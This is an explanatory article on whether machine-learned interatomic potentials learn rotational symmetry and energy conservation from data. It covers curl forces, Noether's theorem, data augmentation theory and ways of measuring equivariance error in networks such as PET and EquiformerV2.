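# Do neural networks learn symmetries and conservation laws from data? How to test it, and where the learned laws fail

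## What it means for a network to obey a physical law

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function reproduces a collection of examples. Examples taken from physics obey laws. For instance, the energy of a molecule does not depend on which way the molecule faces, and the total energy of an isolated system stays constant. An ordinary network's predictions are not guaranteed to obey the same laws. Designers can restrict the network's form so that it obeys a given law whatever its weights are, which makes it a constrained model for that law. If they instead leave the form free and rely on the examples, the model is unconstrained. Chemists and materials scientists now use both kinds to simulate atoms. The laws in that field are exact, so researchers can measure how far an unconstrained model departs from them.

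### One molecule in two orientations

When a water molecule lying flat on a table is stood on end, its bond lengths and angles don't change, so neither does its energy. The energy is *invariant* under rotation, meaning that transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. The forces on the atoms are *equivariant*, meaning that the output transforms along with the input. If one hydrogen sits too far from the oxygen, for example, the force pulling it back turns with the molecule and keeps the same strength.

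One equation covers both cases. For a network f, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, write it as

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x).

Here x is the input (the positions and elements of the atoms), g is a transformation such as a quarter turn about the vertical axis, and ρ(g) is the matrix that applies the same transformation to the output. For the force on an atom, ρ(g) is the ordinary 3×3 rotation matrix. For the energy, ρ(g) is the number 1 and the equation becomes f(gx) = f(x), so invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change. The equation has to hold for every g and every x, but a free network can satisfy it closely for one molecule and badly for the next.

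The transformations form groups, meaning that applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying a single one from the same group, and each has an inverse. Rotations in three dimensions form the group SO(3). Adding inversion, which sends every position **r** to −**r**, gives the larger group O(3). This group also contains mirror reflections, since each is an inversion followed by a half turn. A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy. Adding translations to O(3) gives the group E(3).

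Some outputs are more complicated than a number or an arrow, and it helps to know which of their components a rotation can mix. If two arrows **a** and **b** are attached to the molecule, multiplying each component of one by each component of the other gives nine numbers, which a rotation mixes together. These numbers can be recombined into three sets that do not mix with each other. The first is the dot product **a**·**b**, a single number that never changes. The second is the cross product **a**×**b**, whose three components turn like an arrow. The remaining five combinations mix only among themselves and cannot be split further. Mathematicians call such sets irreducible representations; a plainer name is *symmetry channels*. Each has an angular order ℓ (0, 1 and 2 in this example) and contains 2ℓ+1 numbers. The angular order describes how finely a pattern varies with direction. A pattern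 with ℓ = 0 is the same all round, one with ℓ = 1 has one positive and one negative side, and higher orders have more and narrower lobes. The stress on a crystal is a symmetric 3×3 table, and its six independent entries can be recombined into an ℓ = 0 channel and an ℓ = 2 channel.

Inversion adds a second label, the parity. An ordinary vector changes sign when **r** becomes −**r**. The cross product of two vectors does not, because both factors change sign and the signs cancel, so it rotates like a vector but is called a *pseudovector*. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) gives the case that matters most for energies, the triple product **a**·(**b**×**c**), which is unchanged by any rotation but changes sign under inversion. A network that includes such a *pseudoscalar* in its energy would pass every rotation test and still assign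 different energies to a molecule and its mirror image.

Papers use different conventions for parity. Ordinary patterns of order ℓ pick up a factor (−1)^ℓ under inversion. Lysogorskiy and colleagues record the sign under inversion, so a vector has odd parity. Domina and colleagues instead write σ = +1 for anything that follows the (−1)^ℓ rule and σ = −1 for its pseudo counterpart. In their (ℓ, σ) notation, an energy is (0, +1), a force is (1, +1) and a pseudovector is (1, −1).

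Two further symmetries rarely cause trouble. Moving the whole molecule without rotating it must not change its energy, and neither must swapping the labels of two identical atoms. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* that almost every current network for atoms has both symmetries built in. These networks use the positions of atoms relative to their neighbours and pool their contributions in a way that ignores order. Designers do sometimes leave the network to learn rotation symmetry and the conservation of energy from data, and occasionally inversion symmetry too.

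### Energy conservation as a statement about loops

Energy conservation does not fit the equation above, since it does not compare the output for one input with the output for a transformed copy. It concerns how the forces at neighbouring arrangements of the atoms fit together. Move the atoms along any path that ends where it began, and add up the work that the forces do on the way. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, state the requirement as

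W = ∮ Σⱼ **f**ⱼ · d**r**ⱼ = 0

for every closed path, where **f**ⱼ is the force on atom j and **r**ⱼ its position. Forces with this property are *conservative*. The requirement holds if and only if some energy function V exists whose downhill slope gives the forces, **f**ⱼ = −∂V/∂**r**ⱼ.

If V exists, the work done between two arrangements is the difference in V between them, so the work around a closed path is zero. Conversely, if the work around every closed path is zero, all routes between two arrangements involve the same work. We can then pick a reference arrangement and define V at any other as minus the work done on the way there, and the forces are minus the slope of this V. By Newton's second law, the atoms' kinetic energy grows at the rate Σ **f**ⱼ·**v**ⱼ, where **v**ⱼ are their velocities. V falls at the same rate, so the sum of the two stays constant.

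*First integrals of some two-dimensional integrable Hamiltonian systems* (2024) gives a simple example of a force that fails the test. A particle in a plane feels the force F = (−μy, μx), where μ is a positive constant. The force is perpendicular to the line from the origin to the particle and grows with distance. If the particle moves once counterclockwise around a circle of radius R centred on the origin, a force of strength μR pushes it forward over the whole length 2πR, doing work 2πμR². Since the particle is back where it started, this energy can't have come from a potential that depends only on position. If the particle goes clockwise instead, the force removes the same amount of energy.

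Physicists call such forces *curl forces*. They have nothing to do with friction. Berry's *Six illustrations of curl force dynamics* describes the motion they produce as both nonconservative and nondissipative. Zero work around one loop doesn't rule them out, because the law requires zero work around every loop, and *Integrable curl-force Hamiltonians* (2026) points out that contributions of opposite sign can cancel on special curves.

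### Why Noether's theorem does not settle the matter

Textbooks often derive the conservation of energy from a symmetry, the fact that the laws of physics don't change over time. By a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918, this symmetry implies that energy stays constant. A trained network has fixed weights, so it returns the same forces for the same positions at any time. This seems to mean that its simulated atoms must conserve energy.

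A symmetry need not come with a conservation law. The whirlpool is a counterexample, since it never changes with time either. Noether's theorem assumes that the equations of motion follow from an *action*, the integral over time of a function called the Lagrangian (in ordinary mechanics, kinetic minus potential energy). If a continuous family of transformations leaves the action unchanged, some quantity stays constant along the motion: energy for shifts in time, momentum for shifts in space, angular momentum for rotations. The theorem does not apply when the equations of motion come from no Lagrangian or Hamiltonian (the equivalent function written in positions and momenta).

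Brown (2020), in *Do symmetries "explain" conservation laws?*, uses friction to show that an equation of motion can have a symmetry without the matching conservation law. An object that slows in proportion to its speed obeys an equation that is the same at all times and in all places, yet it loses both energy and momentum. A specially constructed Lagrangian can reproduce the motion, but it contains a factor that grows with time, so it lacks the time-translation symmetry that would conserve energy.

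Curl forces are closer to the case of a network, because they depend on position alone. Yavari and Goriely (2025), in *The Darboux Classification of Curl Forces*, say flatly that Noether's theorem cannot be used for them. That is slightly too strong, as their own survey of earlier work suggests: a subset of curl forces does have a Hamiltonian, of an odd shape. The whirlpool belongs to that subset. For a particle of unit mass, the quantity

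½(vₓ² − v_y²) + μxy

stays constant along every path. It looks like an energy until one notices the minus sign. The particle can speed up in both directions indefinitely while the two terms in the bracket offset each other. So even where the theorem does apply, the quantity it protects need not be the physical energy, and a simulation that heats up without limit gets no help from it.

The same problem arises with momentum and angular momentum. If forces are the negative gradient of an energy that is invariant under translation and rotation, the total force and torque on an isolated molecule are zero. Bigi and colleagues note that a network that predicts forces any other way guarantees neither, even if its forces rotate exactly with the molecule. Subtracting the net force and torque from each prediction fixes this, but there is no equally simple correction for energy.

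### Potentials learned from quantum calculations

An *interatomic potential* is a function that gives the energy V of a set of atoms from their positions and elements. The true potential follows from quantum mechanics, and chemists usually approximate it with density functional theory (DFT), a method that solves for the distribution of the electrons. DFT is accurate enough for many purposes but very slow. Machine-learned potentials are networks trained to reproduce DFT energies and forces with a small fraction of the computation. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of materials structures are now labelled with such energies and forces.

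The main use of a potential is *molecular dynamics*. A program computes the force on every atom, uses Newton's law to advance positions and velocities by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeats. Simulating a nanosecond takes around a million steps, so tiny violations of a law can add up. Other uses include finding the lowest-energy arrangement of atoms and computing the vibrations of a crystal, which also depend mostly on forces.

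This makes potentials unusually well suited to studying learned laws. In most machine learning, nobody knows the rule behind the data, but here the network approximates an equation that physicists can write down and whose symmetries they can prove. The labels are slightly imperfect, though. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues point out that many DFT programs lay a grid over space, which slightly breaks translation and rotation symmetry.

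### Two choices that do not depend on each other

The designer of a network that predicts forces on atoms decides separately whether to build in rotation symmetry and whether to derive the forces from an energy. *Gradient forces* are minus the derivative of a predicted energy, so they are conservative whatever the network's architecture. *Direct forces* come from a separate output that returns three numbers per atom, and they are not derived from an energy.

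*Smooth, exact rotational symmetrization for deep learning on point clouds* (Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, 2023) introduced the Point Edge Transformer (PET), a network that learns rotational symmetry from data. For each atom, PET collects the neighbours within a cutoff distance and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the neighbour's element, its displacement from the central atom in x, y and z coordinates, and any message from earlier rounds. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes the tokens together. Its output tokens contribute to the prediction and serve as messages to the neighbours in the next round. Translation and permutation symmetry are built in, because displacements do not change when the whole structure shifts and the transformer ignores the order of its tokens. The coordinates do change under rotation, and PET learns to compensate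 through *rotational augmentation*, which means training on randomly rotated copies of the examples, with the target forces rotated to match. The original PET potential predicts energies and differentiates them to obtain gradient forces. The 2026 version by Bigi and colleagues adds an optional output for direct forces.

*EquiformerV2* (Liao, Wood and colleagues, 2023) makes the opposite choices. Its network sorts internal features into symmetry channels, with angular orders up to 6 or 8 in the larger experiments, and combines them by multiplication rules that keep each result in a definite channel. It reads the forces from the ℓ = 1 channel of a final block. An ℓ = 1 quantity turns like an arrow, so the forces turn with the molecule. But the network computes the energy in a separate output, and nothing in its design requires the forces to equal the slope of that energy. Its successor, *EquiformerV3*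 (Liao, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), moves to the remaining combination, changing the components so that the predicted energy varies smoothly enough for simulations that conserve energy.

| | Gradient forces | Direct forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Rotation built in** | EquiformerV3 | EquiformerV2 |
| **Rotation learned** | PET | PET with the extra force output; Orb-v3 direct |

The last cell contains Orb-v3 direct, which *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) gives as its example of a network with neither guarantee.

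Exact rotation symmetry does not guarantee energy conservation, as an example with three atoms shows. Atoms A and B attract each other along the line between them, and the pull is weaker when a third atom, C, is closer to A. C feels no force. This rule uses only distances and relative directions, so it respects every rotation and inversion. Suppose we hold A still, pull B away while C is near, move C far away, let B return under the stronger pull, and bring C back. Moving C takes no work, and B's return yields more work than pulling it away requires, so the cycle produces energy even though all three atoms end where they started.

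If a network's energy is exactly invariant under rotation, differentiating f(gx) = f(x) shows that the forces computed from its gradient rotate with the system, even if nothing inside the network is equivariant. So when PET computes forces this way, any error in how they rotate comes from a slight dependence of the energy on orientation. Such a model has a Hamiltonian, so Noether's theorem applies. Because the energy function does not change over time, the simulated energy stays constant apart from the error of the finite time step. Angular momentum can drift because the energy function changes slightly under rotation.

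### Why some designers drop the constraints

Speed is the most obvious reason. Predicting forces directly skips the differentiation step, which makes predictions two to three times faster. Unconstrained networks can also use standard operations that chips and software libraries already run well, whereas equivariant networks need special multiplication rules.

The subtler reason is that guaranteeing a symmetry can limit a network's expressive power. An early way to guarantee invariance was to feed the network only the distances between atoms, but Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti recall that such networks could not distinguish certain arrangements of atoms. Later equivariant designs fixed this, but they still allow only operations that preserve the symmetry, which rules out many architectures that work well elsewhere.

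Those who keep the constraints answer that a symmetric model has fewer coefficients to fit and needs no rotated copies of its data. Lysogorskiy and colleagues also dispute the argument that exact symmetry requires too much computation. Evaluating the equivariant multiplication directly takes a number of operations that grows as the fifth power of the highest angular order, but newer exact methods reduce this to the third power. These researchers see no evidence that computation alone forces anyone to give up exact rotation symmetry, though they do not dispute the other reasons for an unconstrained design, such as ease of training. Behler and colleagues warn that a constraint that emerges from training may behave differently from a built-in one on inputs unlike the training data, and needs its own validation.

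Several recent models avoid part of the dispute by offering both kinds of force. In the 2026 paper, Bigi and colleagues give no single rule for the general question. The answer depends on how much a constraint reduces speed and flexibility, how hard the law is to learn from examples, and how easily a user can detect and correct what the network failed to learn.

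## Estimating in advance whether a law can be learned from examples

Before training anything, a designer can make a rough estimate of how many examples a symmetry demands. In their 2026 paper, Bigi and colleagues do this by counting copies. Augmentation works for other symmetries as it does for rotation, and the count is the number of transformed copies one structure needs before every transformed version of it lies close to some copy. "Close" here means within about 0.1 Å, their rough guess at the distance over which a potential changes substantially. (An ångström, Å, is 10⁻¹⁰ metres; most chemical bonds are one to three of them long.)

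| Symmetry | What the copies must cover | Copies per structure |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | a repeating cell 10 Å on each side | (10/0.1)³ = 10⁶ |
| Order of the atoms | all orderings of 30 neighbours | 30! ≈ 2.7 × 10³² |
| Rotation | a sphere of radius 4 Å | 4π(4/0.1)² ≈ 20,000 |
| Inversion | the structure and its inverted twin | 2 |

The first row applies only to crystals and other periodic structures. A molecule in open space can be anywhere, so no finite number of copies is enough, and a model trained on one range of coordinates would fail outside it. The 4 Å in the third row is roughly the distance to the furthest atom that matters much within one layer of the network. Bigi and colleagues conclude that a million translations are impractical and 30! orderings are impossible. They consider 20,000 rotations attainable, especially since a large dataset already contains similar groups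 of atoms in different orientations.

### The count for rotations is too low, and networks need far fewer

The sphere in the table counts the directions in which one distant atom can point. Once that direction is fixed, the rest of the structure can still turn about the line to that atom. At 4 Å a step of 0.1 Å is an angle of 0.025 radians, so a full turn contains 2π/0.025, or about 250, further steps. Covering all three rotation angles therefore takes 8π²/0.025³ copies, about 5 million. Bigi and colleagues do not make this calculation. (8π² is the volume of the space of rotations, with the angle between two rotations as the distance.)

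The corrected figure for rotation is five times the number of translations in a periodic cell that they dismiss as impractical, but the count does not determine whether a network can learn rotation from examples. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) found that a force-predicting network had largely learned rotation a quarter of the way through its first pass over 950,000 structures. With only 500 structures, it had done so by the fourth pass, after seeing each structure in at most four orientations.

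Covering the orientations with examples must therefore be the wrong requirement. A network is a smooth function, so an example in one orientation also affects its predictions for fairly distant ones. It also uses the same weights for every structure, so what it learns from rotating one molecule carries over to others. A lookup table would need that coverage, because each entry stays blank until a nearby example fills it.

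Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, put numbers on this for a simpler kind of model, one that fits data with a fixed list of r basis functions. Only r_inv independent combinations of these functions are invariant under the symmetry. If each of n examples comes with |S| randomly transformed copies, the expected squared error, beyond that of the best invariant fit, is of order

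r_inv/n + r/(n|S|).

The first term would remain even with every possible copy, and the second comes from using only some of them. The two are equal when |S| = r/r_inv, and copies beyond that number bring little improvement. The size of the symmetry group doesn't appear in the formula.

This number can be far smaller than the covering count. Suppose a model takes one number from each of 30 neighbours, multiplies each by its own weight and adds up the results. It ignores the order of the neighbours only if all 30 weights are equal, so r = 30 and r_inv = 1. Around 30 random orderings are then enough, rather than all 30! of them. A model in which the order can matter in more complicated ways needs more, but the large number in the table does not by itself prove that a network can't learn this symmetry.

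The same formula works for rotation. If an atom has two neighbours at fixed distances, and the energy varies with each neighbour's direction in patterns up to angular order 8 (the highest that EquiformerV2 uses in its larger experiments), there are 9⁴ = 6,561 basis functions. Only 9 independent combinations of these are invariant, meaning they depend only on the angle between the two neighbours, so the ratio is 729. Patterns fine enough to change over 0.025 radians have an angular order of about 125, which gives a ratio of 126³, or about 2 million. The two ways of counting therefore roughly agree when they assume the same fineness. The covering count is so high because it allows the energy to change completely whenever an atom moves 0.1 Å sideways. Order 8 is only a rough guide to real energies, since a deep network can combine coarse features into finer ones, but the number of copies falls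 with the cube of the angular order, so even a loose limit on fineness greatly reduces it.

The second term depends on n|S|, the total number of transformed examples, so a thousand different structures, each in one random orientation, can affect it as much as a thousand rotated copies of a single structure. This supports Bigi and colleagues' claim about large datasets, although the theorem covers fixed basis functions and not networks.

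Shen and colleagues provide more direct evidence for networks. They split the training loss into a part caused by dependence on orientation and a remainder. Early in training, the orientation part had a condition number 1,000 times lower than the remainder. The condition number compares the steepest curvature of the loss with the shallowest, and gradient descent is slow when it is large. Learning to rotate a prediction was therefore easier than learning the forces.

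Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that, for a finite group and a rich enough set of functions, plain averaging guarantees exact symmetry only if it covers the whole group. There are infinitely many rotations, so designers who rely on augmentation should expect only approximate symmetry.

### What training on augmented data guarantees

Even with enough examples, training may not end at a symmetric solution. With squared error and uniformly random rotations, replacing a network's prediction with its average over all rotations never increases the loss, so any dependence on orientation only adds to the loss. But training adjusts the weights and doesn't change the predictions directly, so it may stop before this dependence is gone.

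In *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023) analyze how the weights change during training. Some of the weights an architecture allows, here called symmetric weights, make every layer equivariant. A constrained network can use only these, while an augmented network can start with any weights the architecture allows and move to any others. The key step in their argument is that rotating the input has the same effect on the loss as rotating the weights in the opposite direction. The fully augmented loss is therefore an average over all rotated versions of the weights, so rotating the weights doesn't change it. At symmetric weights, the parts of the gradient that point away from symmetry cancel in this average.

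Among symmetric weights, training can therefore come to rest at the same points in the augmented network as in the constrained one. An augmented network that starts with symmetric weights also keeps them if training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

These results need several conditions:

- The group must be compact, which roughly means that no transformation runs off to infinity. Rotations qualify and unlimited translations don't.
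- The loss must be the same when prediction and target rotate together.
- The activation functions between the layers must commute with the symmetry.
- The architecture must not favour a direction. An image filter in the shape of a cross is fine for quarter turns, because a quarter turn gives another cross. A lopsided filter isn't.
- For the second result, the trainable numbers must also be coordinates along perpendicular directions of equal scale in the space of weights.

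The third condition is a problem for atoms because ordinary activation functions act on each hidden number separately. They commute with a quarter turn of an image, which only rearranges the pixels, but not with a rotation that mixes x, y and z components. Nordenfors and colleagues say that point clouds, which include sets of atomic positions, need more care.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training moves the weights toward symmetric ones. Symmetric weights can be unstable, so that any small perturbation drives the network away from them. For example, suppose the first layer of a simple network multiplies atomic coordinates by weights, and all those weights are set to zero. The predicted energy is perfectly invariant because it no longer depends on the coordinates. The augmented gradient on these weights is also zero, because the contributions from different orientations cancel.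 Exact gradient descent would therefore never leave this useless solution. A little noise lets the network escape, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will later reach a better symmetric solution.

Nordenfors and colleagues tested the drift on 90 small image networks. They first trained the networks to classify handwritten digits under a constraint that made them invariant to quarter turns, then removed the constraint and continued training with augmentation. In the configuration that met all the conditions, 50 steps of full gradient descent moved the weights only about 10⁻⁷ away from symmetry. After 50 steps on random batches of 100 images, the distance was about 5 × 10⁻³, and with single-image batches the weights drifted far from symmetry. Practical training uses random batches and usually starts from random weights that are not symmetric.

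Researchers know only in special cases whether training leads a network from such a start to symmetry. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) studies networks with no activation functions. In these networks, augmentation and built-in invariance give the same critical points, all of which are saddles except the global optimum. Another case is a loss with a single minimum. Rotating the weights at that minimum must give a minimum, and since there is only one, the rotation leaves the weights unchanged, so the minimum is symmetric. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) applies this reasoning to networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. Ordinary networks have many minima, though, and rotating one may give another.

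A stronger theorem holds for the average of many networks. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) considers infinitely many networks that start from random weights and train on randomly transformed batches. If neither the architecture nor the distribution of starting weights favours a direction, every network has an equally likely partner with rotated weights, whose predictions are rotated versions of the first network's throughout training. The asymmetries therefore cancel exactly in the mean prediction. Gaussian starting weights satisfy the condition on the distribution. When 1,000 image networks were trained on digits, their combined prediction was the same for an average of 3.97 of the four quarter-turned versions of a digit. For photographs of objects, which were unlike anything in the training data, the average was 3.89.

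The cancellation also holds before training begins, when the predictions are worthless. According to the theorem, augmentation preserves the symmetry of the collection but need not make any single member symmetric. The experiments suggest that augmentation may do more than preserve symmetry, because even collections that started out asymmetric became more symmetric as they trained, but nobody has proved that this happens in general.

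In *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) look for a similar benefit within one training run by averaging the network's weights from near the end of the run. Close to a symmetric minimum, the noise from random batches splits into one part that keeps the weights symmetric and another that doesn't. Averaging T snapshots of the weights, taken far enough apart, reduces the loss due to the second part by a factor of about T. But Huang and colleagues assume that training has already come close to a symmetric minimum. For a realistic single network, this assumption rests on experiments.

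### Why no augmentation teaches energy conservation

Data augmentation is easy with a symmetry, which turns one labelled example into another without new calculations. Conservation of energy provides no such second example, because the forces at one arrangement of the atoms don't constrain the forces at any other single arrangement. In fact, no finite set of force labels at distinct arrangements can contradict the law, because some smooth energy function always fits them. We can give the function the required slope in a small region around each arrangement and let it do something else in between.

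As Bigi and colleagues explain in *The dark side of the forces*, conservation is a symmetry of derivatives rather than of inputs. If the forces come from an energy V, then

∂f_iα/∂r_jβ = ∂f_jβ/∂r_iα,

where i and j label atoms and α and β stand for x, y or z. Suppose we nudge atom 2 in the y direction and record how the force on atom 1 changes in the x direction. Nudging atom 1 by the same small amount along x must change the force on atom 2 along y equally, because both changes come from the same mixed second derivative of V.

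The table of all these derivatives is the *Jacobian* of the forces, and conservation requires it to be symmetric. For 30 atoms with three coordinates each, it has 90 rows and 90 columns. Its 8,010 off-diagonal entries form 4,005 pairs, and the two entries in each pair must be equal at every arrangement of the atoms. (The 2026 paper by Bigi and colleagues gives 8,010 constraints, which counts each pair twice.)

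To test all of them with data at one arrangement, one would compare the forces on the original structure with those on 90 copies, each with a single coordinate slightly shifted. Unlike a rotated copy, each shifted copy needs its own quantum calculation. Training on the second derivatives of the energy would provide the same information directly, if the dataset included them.

Training can also penalise asymmetry in the network's Jacobian. This needs no labels, because the law requires the matrix to be symmetric whatever its entries are. But computing the full matrix takes 3N evaluations for N atoms, or 90 for this structure, which both papers describe as too much computation for routine use.

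A model that predicts forces directly has to infer the law from its training data. Some of the information comes from structures that are close together, such as snapshots from the same simulation, because the difference between their forces gives an estimate of the forces' derivatives. If two structures are a distance h apart and each force label has an error of up to ε, the estimated derivative can be wrong by up to 2ε/h, so closer structures need more accurate labels.

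The rest comes from fitting the forces well. The true forces are conservative, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would be conservative too, and Bigi and colleagues argue that a model must conserve energy at least up to its force error. If the predicted forces, taken together as one long vector, are always within ε of the true ones, the work around a closed path of length L is at most εL. This limit grows with the length of the path, so it can be large for a simulation of a million steps. The force error doesn't limit the Jacobian in the same way, because a ripple of height ε and wavelength λ in the predicted forces has a slope of up to 2πε/λ. Two models with the same force error can therefore differ widely in how asymmetric their Jacobians are.

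## Measuring how well a trained network respects rotation

A user can test a trained network's rotation symmetry without any quantum calculations, because the test only compares the network's predictions with one another. The user rotates one structure into many orientations, predicts the forces in each, and rotates each prediction back to the original orientation. An exactly equivariant network would give identical forces every time, so the spread in the predictions measures how far the network is from exact equivariance.

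### The equivariance error

Domina and colleagues define the equivariance error of a network f on a structure x as

A(f, x) = √⟨ ‖ f(hx) − ⟨ρ(g⁻¹) f(ghx)⟩_g ‖² ⟩_h.

The angle brackets are averages over all rotations, weighted equally. For the group O(3), they also include the inverted structures. The inner average is the consensus prediction for the structure in orientation h. It is computed by rotating that structure further by every g, rotating each prediction back by the same g, and averaging the results. The outer average measures how far the actual predictions lie from the consensus. A is therefore a standard deviation and has the units of the output, which are electronvolts (eV) for an energy and eV/Å for a force.

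Anyone applying this formula literally to n rotations would need about n² predictions, because the structure appears in all the combined orientations gh. Domina and colleagues prove that a single average is enough:

A(f, x) = √( ⟨‖f(gx)‖²⟩_g − ‖⟨ρ(g⁻¹) f(gx)⟩_g‖² ).

This is the rule that a variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. It applies here because rotating a vector back doesn't change its length.

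The result doesn't depend on the structure's starting orientation, and adding an exactly equivariant function to the network doesn't change the result. The second property is useful because the shorter formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If an energy of 100 eV varies by 0.001 eV, the two terms differ by one part in 10¹⁰, but single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits. Subtracting a constant from all the energies first avoids this loss of precision.

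A network that predicts zero for everything has A = 0, so it is perfectly equivariant. When Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict stress, the equivariance error of the ℓ = 0 part rose during training because the network began by predicting almost no stress. An equivariance error therefore means little without the model's ordinary error for comparison. For the trained PET model, the median ratio of equivariance error to ordinary error was 10% for energies, 31% for direct forces and 26% for directly predicted stresses.

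### Which rotations to try

Suppose a network's predicted energy changes as a molecule turns through an angle θ about a vertical axis:

E(θ) = E₀ + ε cos 4θ.

The true energy is constant. The mean of the prediction is E₀ and the mean of cos² is ½, so the equivariance error for these rotations is ε/√2. A tester who tries only four quarter turns measures an error of zero from any starting orientation, because cos 4θ repeats every 90° and the predicted energy is the same each time.

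Eight equally spaced turns don't fix this either. The energies then alternate between E₀ + ε cos 4θ₀ and E₀ − ε cos 4θ₀, where θ₀ is the starting angle, and the estimate is ε|cos 4θ₀|. The correct value is ε/√2, so the estimate can be anywhere from zero to √2 times that, depending on θ₀. Five turns give exactly ε/√2, but they fail if the energy also contains a cos θ term. Squaring the sum of the two cosine terms then produces a cos 5θ term, which has the same value at all five points and so doesn't average to zero as it would over a full rotation.

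Squaring a signal whose highest frequency is L produces frequencies up to 2L, and 2L + 1 equally spaced points average all of them correctly. Here L = 4, so nine equally spaced turns are enough.

Rotations in three dimensions need three angles. Domina and colleagues sample two of them with a Lebedev grid, a set of directions on a sphere chosen to average smooth functions exactly up to a given order, here 2L. They sample the third at 2L + 1 or more equally spaced values. With L = 4, this gives at least 38 directions times nine turns, or 342 rotations, and twice as many if the test includes inversion. The result is exact only if the predictions contain no angular detail finer than order L. Nobody knows that in advance, so a sensible check is to repeat the test on a finer grid and see whether A changes.

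Rotations can instead be picked at random. Shen and colleagues found that five to ten were enough for a stable estimate on their molecular tasks. Random angles can't line up systematically with a pattern as quarter turns do. But a small sample always lies closer to its own average than to the true one, so the squared spread of N samples comes out too small. Multiplying it by N/(N − 1) corrects this, which adds 25% for five rotations. Random rotations work well for averaging over a large test set, where the noise cancels, but a grid is safer for judging a single structure.

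Some tests of rotation cover only quarter turns. One of the networks that Shen and colleagues studied represents molecules as densities on a cubic grid, and they rotated the molecules only by multiples of 90° because other angles would require interpolation between cells. A low error on this test leaves the orientations in between untested. Tests of image classifiers can have a similar gap. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* that shifting pictures by whole pixels completely misses errors due to aliasing, where detail too fine for the pixel grid shows up as a false coarse pattern. Potentials that take atomic coordinates as input can be tested at any angle, since rotating the coordinates introduces only rounding error.

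The symmetry of the test structure can also hide an error. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) took a simple formula that respects every rotation and deliberately broke its symmetry by adding an energy term that refers to a fixed axis in the laboratory. On a compact, highly symmetric cluster of 13 atoms, the extra energy was the same in every orientation to within rounding error, so a test of energies alone would have missed the problem. The forces, however, did not turn with the cluster. Forces depend on how the energy changes when the cluster is distorted, and the extra energy of a slightly distorted cluster does vary with orientation.

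### Splitting a signal into symmetry channels

The equivariance error gives the size of the asymmetry but not its kind. For that, Domina and colleagues calculate how much of a signal t belongs to each symmetry channel α, meaning each pair (ℓ, σ) of angular order and parity:

B_α(t, x) = d_α² ⟨ ‖ ⟨χ_α(h⁻¹) t(hgx)⟩_h ‖² ⟩_g.

Here d_α = 2ℓ + 1 is the number of components in the channel, and χ_α(h) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix by which h acts on them. For a rotation by an angle ω, this sum is 1 when ℓ = 0, 1 + 2 cos ω when ℓ = 1, and 1 + 2 cos ω + 2 cos 2ω when ℓ = 2. The inner average uses these sums as weights, so contributions from every other channel cancel. The outer average gives the mean square of what is left. Over all channels, the B values add up to the mean square of the whole signal, much as the power spectrum of a sound adds up to its total power. For rotations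 about a single axis, the calculation becomes an ordinary Fourier series, and the toy energy splits into E₀² at frequency 0 and ε²/2 at frequency 4.

For inverted structures, χ_α includes an extra factor of σ(−1)^ℓ, which accounts for parity. Suppose a network predicts 1.0 eV for a molecule and 1.2 eV for its mirror image, in every orientation. The average, 1.1 eV, goes into the scalar channel (0, +1), and half the difference, 0.1 eV, goes into the pseudoscalar channel (0, −1). Their squares, 1.21 and 0.01, add up to the mean square of the two predictions.

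For a single number such as an energy, everything outside the (0, +1) channel is error, so the decomposition contains the equivariance error, but this isn't true for forces. If a network predicted every force perfectly and then swapped the x and y components, each component would still vary with orientation in an ℓ = 1 pattern. The whole signal would sit in the ℓ = 1 channels, as it does for correct forces, yet the predictions wouldn't rotate with the molecule, and A would be √(8/9), or 94%, of the length of the force. The channels are most useful for finding out what contaminates an output and for studying hidden layers, where there is no required way for the numbers to rotate.

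### Other measures and what they miss

Shen and colleagues' split of the loss also provides a measure of the missing symmetry, as a share of the total. With squared error, the split is exact:

L = L_mean + L_equiv.

L_mean is the loss that remains if each prediction is replaced by its average over all rotations of the input, with each output rotated back before averaging. L_equiv is the mean of A² divided by the number of output components, so L_equiv/L is the fraction of the loss that perfect averaging would remove. For other convex losses, L_equiv is defined as L minus L_mean, which can't be negative.

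The share was about 0.1% to 0.3% for EScAIP, their force-predicting network. For Proteína, which generates protein shapes by gradually turning noise into a structure, it reached about 6% at one stage of the process. The share is a ratio of squared errors, so it is smaller than the ratio of the errors themselves. A share of 0.1% corresponds to an equivariance error of about 3% of the model's root-mean-square error. The 31% that Domina and colleagues report for PET's direct forces corresponds to a share of roughly 10%, and removing it would lower the force error by only about 5%. The share also depends on the model's other errors, so a poor model can have a tiny share simply because its total loss is large. EScAIP's share rose from 0.1% to 0.3% in one training run because its other errors kept shrinking after the orientation part had levelled off.

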